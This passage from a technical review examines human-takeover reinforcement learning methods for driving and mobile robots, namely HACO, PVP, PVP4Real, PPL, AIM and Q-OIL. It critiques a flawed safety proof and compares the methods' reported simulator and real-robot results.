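| Setting | Original | PVP paper |
|---|---|---|
| Stored steps per update (batch size) | 1,024 | 128 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Weight on the comparison of human and agent actions | 10 | 1 |

Smaller batches make each update noisier, and a higher learning rate amplifies that noise. The weight may matter more, because cutting it from 10 to 1 shrinks the hidden bonus for human driving tenfold without changing the intervention cost. This shifts the balance between copying the person and avoiding takeovers, and HACO has no mechanism to restore it.

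Neither paper ran HACO with both sets of settings and the same supervisor, so this explanation remains untested. Every rerun also used HACO as a baseline that the researchers wanted their own method to outperform, so they had little reason to tune it. The results from Wisconsin suggest that the original score was probably not a fluke, but the reruns suggest that HACO is sensitive to its settings, its controls or both.

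### Does the safety proof hold?

Li and colleagues also present a proof that a competent supervisor limits the danger during training. It concerns the behaviour policy $\pi_b$, the mixture of agent and person that drives the car. The quantity $V_{\pi_b}$ is the expected number of unsafe actions, with later ones shrunk by the discount factor $\gamma$. If every action were unsafe, $V_{\pi_b}$ would be $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. The theorem states that

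$$V_{\pi_b} \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\epsilon + \kappa + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon^2}{1-\gamma}K'\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is an upper limit, across all states, on the probability that the person's own action is unsafe. Li and colleagues describe $\kappa$ as a limit on the probability that the person fails to stop an unsafe agent action. $K'$ measures the person's tolerance as the area of the set of actions they would accept. This area is at most 4 in MetaDrive, because steering and acceleration each range from −1 to 1.

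The assumption about $\epsilon$ is stricter than it looks because it applies to every possible state. If a crash is already unavoidable, every action is unsafe and $\epsilon$ has to be 1. The assumption can hold only if the person always takes over early enough to keep the car out of such states.

The formula also contains an algebra error. The proof starts from the risk of the person driving alone, which is at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. It then adds the extra risk from letting the agent act, which it limits to

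$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\kappa + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}K'\right]$$

Adding the two gives the theorem's formula with $\epsilon$ in the last term. In the final line of the proof, $\epsilon$ becomes $\epsilon^2$ without justification.

The difference is large when $\epsilon$ is small. If $\epsilon$ and $\kappa$ are both 0.001 and $K'$ is 4, the printed formula gives a limit of about 0.24, which would be a strong guarantee. The corrected formula gives about 40, not far below the worst possible value of 100.

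Even with the exponent corrected, the proof fails because it also drops a probability density from its formulas, which is valid only if the density is at most 1. For continuous actions such as steering, a policy assigns a density to each action, and the probability of a set of actions is the density added up over the set's area. A policy that spreads its choices evenly over a square with sides of 0.1 therefore has a density of 100 inside the square.

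The formula for $\kappa$ measures the area of the unsafe actions that the person would allow, not the probability that the agent chooses one. Suppose the person has a blind spot with an area of 0.001 in every state, and the agent's policy lies entirely inside it. Then $\kappa$ is 0.001, but every action the agent takes is unsafe and the person stops none of them. $V_{\pi_b}$ is 100, so the theorem is false as stated, with or without the square.

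A simpler argument does work if $\kappa$ is the probability that the agent proposes an unsafe action and the person lets it through. An unsafe action can reach the car only in that way or through the person's own mistake during a takeover. In the PVP paper, Peng and colleagues use this argument to get

$$S_{\pi_b} \le \frac{\kappa + \epsilon\,\psi}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\psi$ is the share of steps on which the person is in control. $S_{\pi_b}$ counts all actions that go against the person's intentions, including unsafe ones. With the same error rates and HACO's takeover share of 28%, the limit is about 0.13. The printed HACO formula therefore gives a reasonable answer in this example, even though its proof is wrong.

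The newer proof also has gaps, but they are easier to repair. Its assumptions are worded in terms of shared control, but its formulas average the person's errors over the states they would reach driving alone, when the proof needs the states that the person and agent reach together. A good driver rarely ends up half off the road when driving alone, so a low error rate in those conditions is little evidence of how well they rescue an agent. This may only be a mistake in the notation.

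Even an average over the right states can understate mistakes in emergencies. Takeovers tend to happen in difficult situations, where the person's error rate may be well above $\epsilon$. Multiplying $\epsilon$ by $\psi$ is then unjustified. Leaving out $\psi$ fixes this and raises the limit in the example from 0.13 to 0.2.

Neither paper measured $\epsilon$ or $\kappa$, so the formulas don't predict how many crashes a particular supervisor will allow. They also don't apply to the trained agent driving alone. For example, an agent that proposed a dangerous action at every step would crash almost immediately on its own, but if a person almost always caught those actions, $\psi$ would be close to 1 and the limit would still be about 0.2.

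## What did PVP and later methods change?

Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) keeps HACO's arrangement, in which a person watches and takes over while the agent never sees a reward. The main change is that the proxy values now have fixed targets. At each takeover step, Peng and colleagues train the value network to score the human action at +1 and the overridden agent action at −1, by making this loss as small as possible:

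$$\bigl[Q(s,a_h) - 1\bigr]^2 + \bigl[Q(s,a_n) + 1\bigr]^2$$

TD learning without a reward then spreads these values to the rest of the drive, as in HACO. The policy learns to choose the action with the highest value. PVP has no entropy bonus and no intervention value.

### Keeping the values within bounds

Multiplying out the squares shows how close the two methods are:

$$2\bigl[Q(s,a_n) - Q(s,a_h)\bigr] + Q(s,a_n)^2 + Q(s,a_h)^2 + 2$$

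The bracket is HACO's comparison of the two actions, counted twice. The constant 2 doesn't affect training, so the only addition is the two squared terms, which penalise values far from zero. The value of an overridden action therefore stops at −1 instead of falling indefinitely.

The difference also affects the values of human actions. Suppose the person takes over and never hands back control, and the agent has learned to choose the same actions. HACO's loss acts like a reward of 0.5 for each step of human driving, so with $\gamma$ at 0.99 the value would climb to 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50. In PVP, if both losses have equal weight, the value of a human action settles halfway between +1 and the TD target, which is 0.99 under the same conditions.

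This may be why PVP works without an intervention cost. Bad driving that leads to a takeover can still gain value, but only up to a limit. None of the paper's ablations tests whether adding an intervention cost would help.

Bounded values are especially useful with a gamepad. People tend to push the stick as far as it will go, so many of the recorded actions are full steering or full acceleration. With HACO's loss, the values of these extreme actions keep rising and the policy soon copies them. HACO never reached the destination when people trained it with a gamepad, whereas PVP had its highest success rate with one:

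| Control device | Steps driven by the person | Training violations | Violations per test drive | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | 26% | 12 | 1.54 | 0.808 |
| Gamepad | 19% | 21 | 1.31 | 0.920 |
| Keyboard | 37% | 77 | 0.90 | 0.857 |

These are MetaDrive results after 40,000 training steps. The keyboard figures average several runs, but the others seem to come from one run each, so they aren't enough to conclude that a gamepad works better than a wheel. As in the HACO reruns, each score comes from the best version found during training, which inflates the results for both methods.

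PVP clearly outperforms HACO only against reruns of HACO. Compared with HACO's original results, PVP was about as successful and no safer. The reruns also changed HACO's learning rate, while PVP kept the original.

### Remembering rare corrections

As the agent improves, takeovers become rare, and a growing share of the stored data comes from the agent's own driving. HACO draws its training batches at random from all stored steps. If 5% of those steps come from takeovers, a batch of 100 contains about five human actions.

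Peng and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes forgot how to pull away at the start of a drive, even after the person had demonstrated it several times. Pulling away takes only a moment, so it rarely appeared in a batch. PVP therefore stores human and agent steps separately and draws half of each batch from each store, much as IWR does for imitation, so a batch of 100 always contains 50 human actions.

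### Making the agent easier to supervise

HACO's random policy makes the car jitter. The supervisors found the car tiring to watch and correct, and they found it hard to respond when it suddenly veered towards the roadside. PVP's policy is deterministic, so it always chooses the same action in the same state.

Peng and colleagues tested the steering of saved HACO and PVP agents on a straight road in CARLA, where steering should stay close to zero. HACO's steering became less stable as training went on, while PVP learned to keep its lane.

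Five students rated each method on three scales from 1 to 5, where a higher stress score means less stress:

| Question | HG-DAgger | IWR | HACO | PVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent do what you intend? | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Does it learn and perform well? | 2.2 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| How relaxed was the training? | 3.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.7 |

With five people, the small difference in stress between PVP and IWR means little. The gap between PVP and HACO is much larger and fits the complaints about jitter.

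### Which changes mattered?

In CARLA, PVP reached its destination in 73% of test drives after 24,000 steps, compared with 60% for IWR and 40% for HACO. Peng and colleagues then changed one part of PVP at a time:

| Version of PVP | Human-driven steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 6,600 | 0.73 |
| HACO's comparison instead of fixed targets | 8,000 | 0.27 |
| No equal sampling | 2,800 | 0.33 |
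| No learning from the agent's free driving | 4,200 | 0.33 |
| Random policy | 12,300 | 0.20 |
| Environment reward added | 4,400 | 0.47 |

Every change made the agent worse, but each altered version seems to have been run only once. The amount of human driving also varied more than fourfold, which could account for some of the differences. The random version used soft actor-critic instead of TD3, the deterministic algorithm behind PVP, so it differed from PVP in more than randomness. Making HACO's policy deterministic did not improve it.

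The drop after adding the reward is surprising, since the agent had more information. The success rate also fell in MetaDrive, from 0.857 to 0.755. Peng and colleagues suggest that the reward may not match what people want. Another possible reason is that the reward produces values too large to fit the targets of +1 and −1. For example, a car that earns one point per metre and covers a metre per step would have a value of about 100.

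PVP also learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V in 16 minutes, with 1,200 human-driven steps. All these experiments used real people but no real vehicles. PVP assumes that the person pays attention throughout and always demonstrates good driving.

### From simulators to real robots

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, adapted PVP to train two real robots, a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a four-wheeled delivery robot. Their version, PVP4Real, adds behavioural cloning. The policy is still trained to choose actions with high proxy values, but it is also trained directly to copy the person's actions during takeovers. The cloning keeps the policy close to actions the person has demonstrated.

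The delivery robot learned to move along a corridor while avoiding obstacles and people, using colour and depth images. Both robots also learned to follow a person around an empty car park, using a separate program that located the person in the camera image. Each task took 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision, and the whole process finished within 15 minutes.

The researchers ran 20 trials of each sub-task. Their only real-world baseline was behavioural cloning, trained on about 2,000 steps of human demonstrations:

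| Robot and sub-task | PVP4Real | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot, corridor: moving straight | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Delivery robot, corridor: fixed obstacles | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Delivery robot, corridor: moving person | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Delivery robot, corridor: emergency stop | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Delivery robot, following: straight | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Delivery robot, following: left curve | 0.80 | 0.60 |
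| Delivery robot, following: right curve | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Delivery robot, following: sudden stop | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Go2, following: straight | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Go2, following: left curve | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Go2, following: right curve | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Go2, following: sharp turn | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Go2, following: sudden stop | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The sharp turn was new because the person being followed never made one during training. The results show that learning from takeovers can work with noisy cameras and real motors. But 20 successes in 20 trials are still compatible with a failure rate of about 14%, which would be far too high for a car.

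The robot trials also can't show how much the added imitation contributed, because they didn't include PVP or HG-DAgger as a baseline. The evidence for that comes from MetaDrive, where PVP4Real needed less expert driving than PVP. The supervisor in MetaDrive was a simulated expert that took over whenever it assigned the agent's action a low enough probability.

Other researchers have adapted PVP for road driving. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) replaces each single proxy value with a probability distribution, which also helps estimate how confident the policy is. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) uses a similar distribution in a method for real-world driving. Simulators are still common in newer work. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), tested in MetaDrive and CARLA, reports better safety than earlier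 takeover methods, including under simulated disturbances.

### Learning more from each takeover

A takeover keeps the agent out of the most dangerous states, so it gets little practice in them. Predictive Preference Learning (PPL), which Cai and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses predicted states to make up for this lack of practice.

When a car is heading towards a traffic cone, PPL predicts where it will be over the next second if it keeps repeating its current action. The person sees this path on screen and can take over before the car gets close. If they do, PPL assumes that their correction would also be better than the agent's action in the next four predicted states, so one takeover step provides five training examples, including the one from the original state.

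PPL has no proxy value. It trains the policy directly, by cloning the person's actions and by minimising this loss in the current and predicted states $\tilde s$:

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\beta \log \pi(a_h|\tilde s) - \beta \log \pi(a_n|\tilde s)\bigr)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss shrinks as the policy makes the human action more likely than the agent's.

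The assumption becomes less reliable for predicted states further ahead. Steering gently to the left may avoid a cone ten metres away but not one directly in front of the car. In MetaDrive, using four predicted states worked best, and performance eventually fell as more were added.

With real people, PPL reached a success rate of 0.76 after 10,000 steps, while PVP reached 0.46. The person drove for 2,900 steps with PPL and 4,900 with PVP. This shows that PPL learns faster, but not that it ends up driving better, because PVP had only a quarter of its earlier training budget.

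In separate MetaDrive tests with a simulated expert, PPL reached a success rate of 0.80 after 6,000 steps, while PVP reached 0.56 after 10,000. The expert used the same takeover rule for both methods, so the display of the predicted path can't explain PPL's lead in these tests. Removing the predicted preferences and keeping only the cloning reduced PPL's success rate from 0.81 to 0.42 at 10,000 steps.

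### Reducing the need to watch

HACO, PVP and PPL require someone to watch the whole time, even when the agent drives well. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) introduces AIM, a method in which the agent requests help instead. The expert watches only the first two drives.

AIM reverses PVP's labels. It trains a value network to give −1 to the expert's action and +1 to an agent action that differs clearly from it, so a high value means an expert would probably take over. The agent requests help if its proposed action scores higher than about 95% of the actions stored from when it drove itself. It resumes control once its proposals are close to the expert's actions again. TD learning spreads the values to earlier steps, so the agent can request help before it makes a mistake.

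The researchers gave each method 2,000 steps of the expert's time, counting both watching and driving. AIM reached a success rate of 0.82 in MetaDrive and PVP reached 0.62. But AIM trained for 7,700 steps and PVP for only 2,000, because unwatched steps did not count towards the limit. The expert drove for 1,900 steps with AIM and 400 with PVP, so AIM reduced the time the expert spent watching, but not the time spent driving.

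These tests used only a simulated expert, which can respond immediately. A person who had been doing something else would need time to understand the situation, and no one would catch a danger that AIM failed to predict. In *UniIntervene++*, the second agent also chooses the corrective action.

### Coping with imperfect supervisors

If the agent learns to copy its supervisor, the supervisor's weaknesses can limit it. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cautious teacher behind a slow vehicle. EGPO's rule would stop the agent from trying to overtake, since the teacher wouldn't overtake.

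Their method, Teacher-Student Shared Control, triggers a takeover only if the student's action would lead to a much lower expected return:

$$V^{\pi_t}(s) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_s}\bigl[Q^{\pi_t}(s,a)\bigr] > \varepsilon$$

The first term is the expected return if the teacher $\pi_t$ drives from the current state. The second is the expected return if the student $\pi_s$ chooses the next action and the teacher drives from then on. The student can overtake if the expected return is high enough, and in tests it earned more reward than its imperfect teacher. But estimating the teacher's returns requires an environment reward. The teacher in these tests was a trained program, and no such estimate is available for a human driver.

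In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan train a separate *gating agent* to decide when to request a takeover. The person drives for a fixed number of steps, then judges whether the request was justified and whether this takeover went better than the last one. The gating agent learns from these judgments. The driving agent receives −1 for the step before each takeover and 0 for its other steps, and it doesn't learn from the person's driving.

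The researchers tested this method in MetaDrive with real people who had little or no experience of the simulator, and added random control delays. After 20,000 steps, its success rate was 0.40, compared with 0.17 for PVP. The person was involved in 40% of the steps instead of all of them. But the agent averaged 5.8 safety violations per test drive, barely fewer than PVP's 6.1. In further tests on simulated walking robots, trained programs of varying skill replaced the people.

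Real supervisors may also differ from simulated ones in when they take over. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm. People tended to take over after a period without progress rather than after a single bad action, and their corrections were often poor. Six learning algorithms ranked in the same order with a simulated supervisor based on progress as they did with real people. The rankings agreed less well when the simulated supervisor judged individual actions.

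Q-OIL adds a bonus for human actions but uses two value networks to stop that bonus from spreading to the steps before the takeover. This addresses the same incentive to provoke takeovers that HACO's intervention cost was meant to remove. Unlike HACO and PVP, Q-OIL also learns from a task reward.

The findings about robot arms may not apply fully to driving, where people often take over to prevent a crash rather than to restart progress. In the PPL experiments, Cai and colleagues tested seven methods with real people and with a simulated expert. Only HACO and IWR changed places in the rankings, but the success rates were less similar. HACO's was more than three times as high with the simulated expert as with people.
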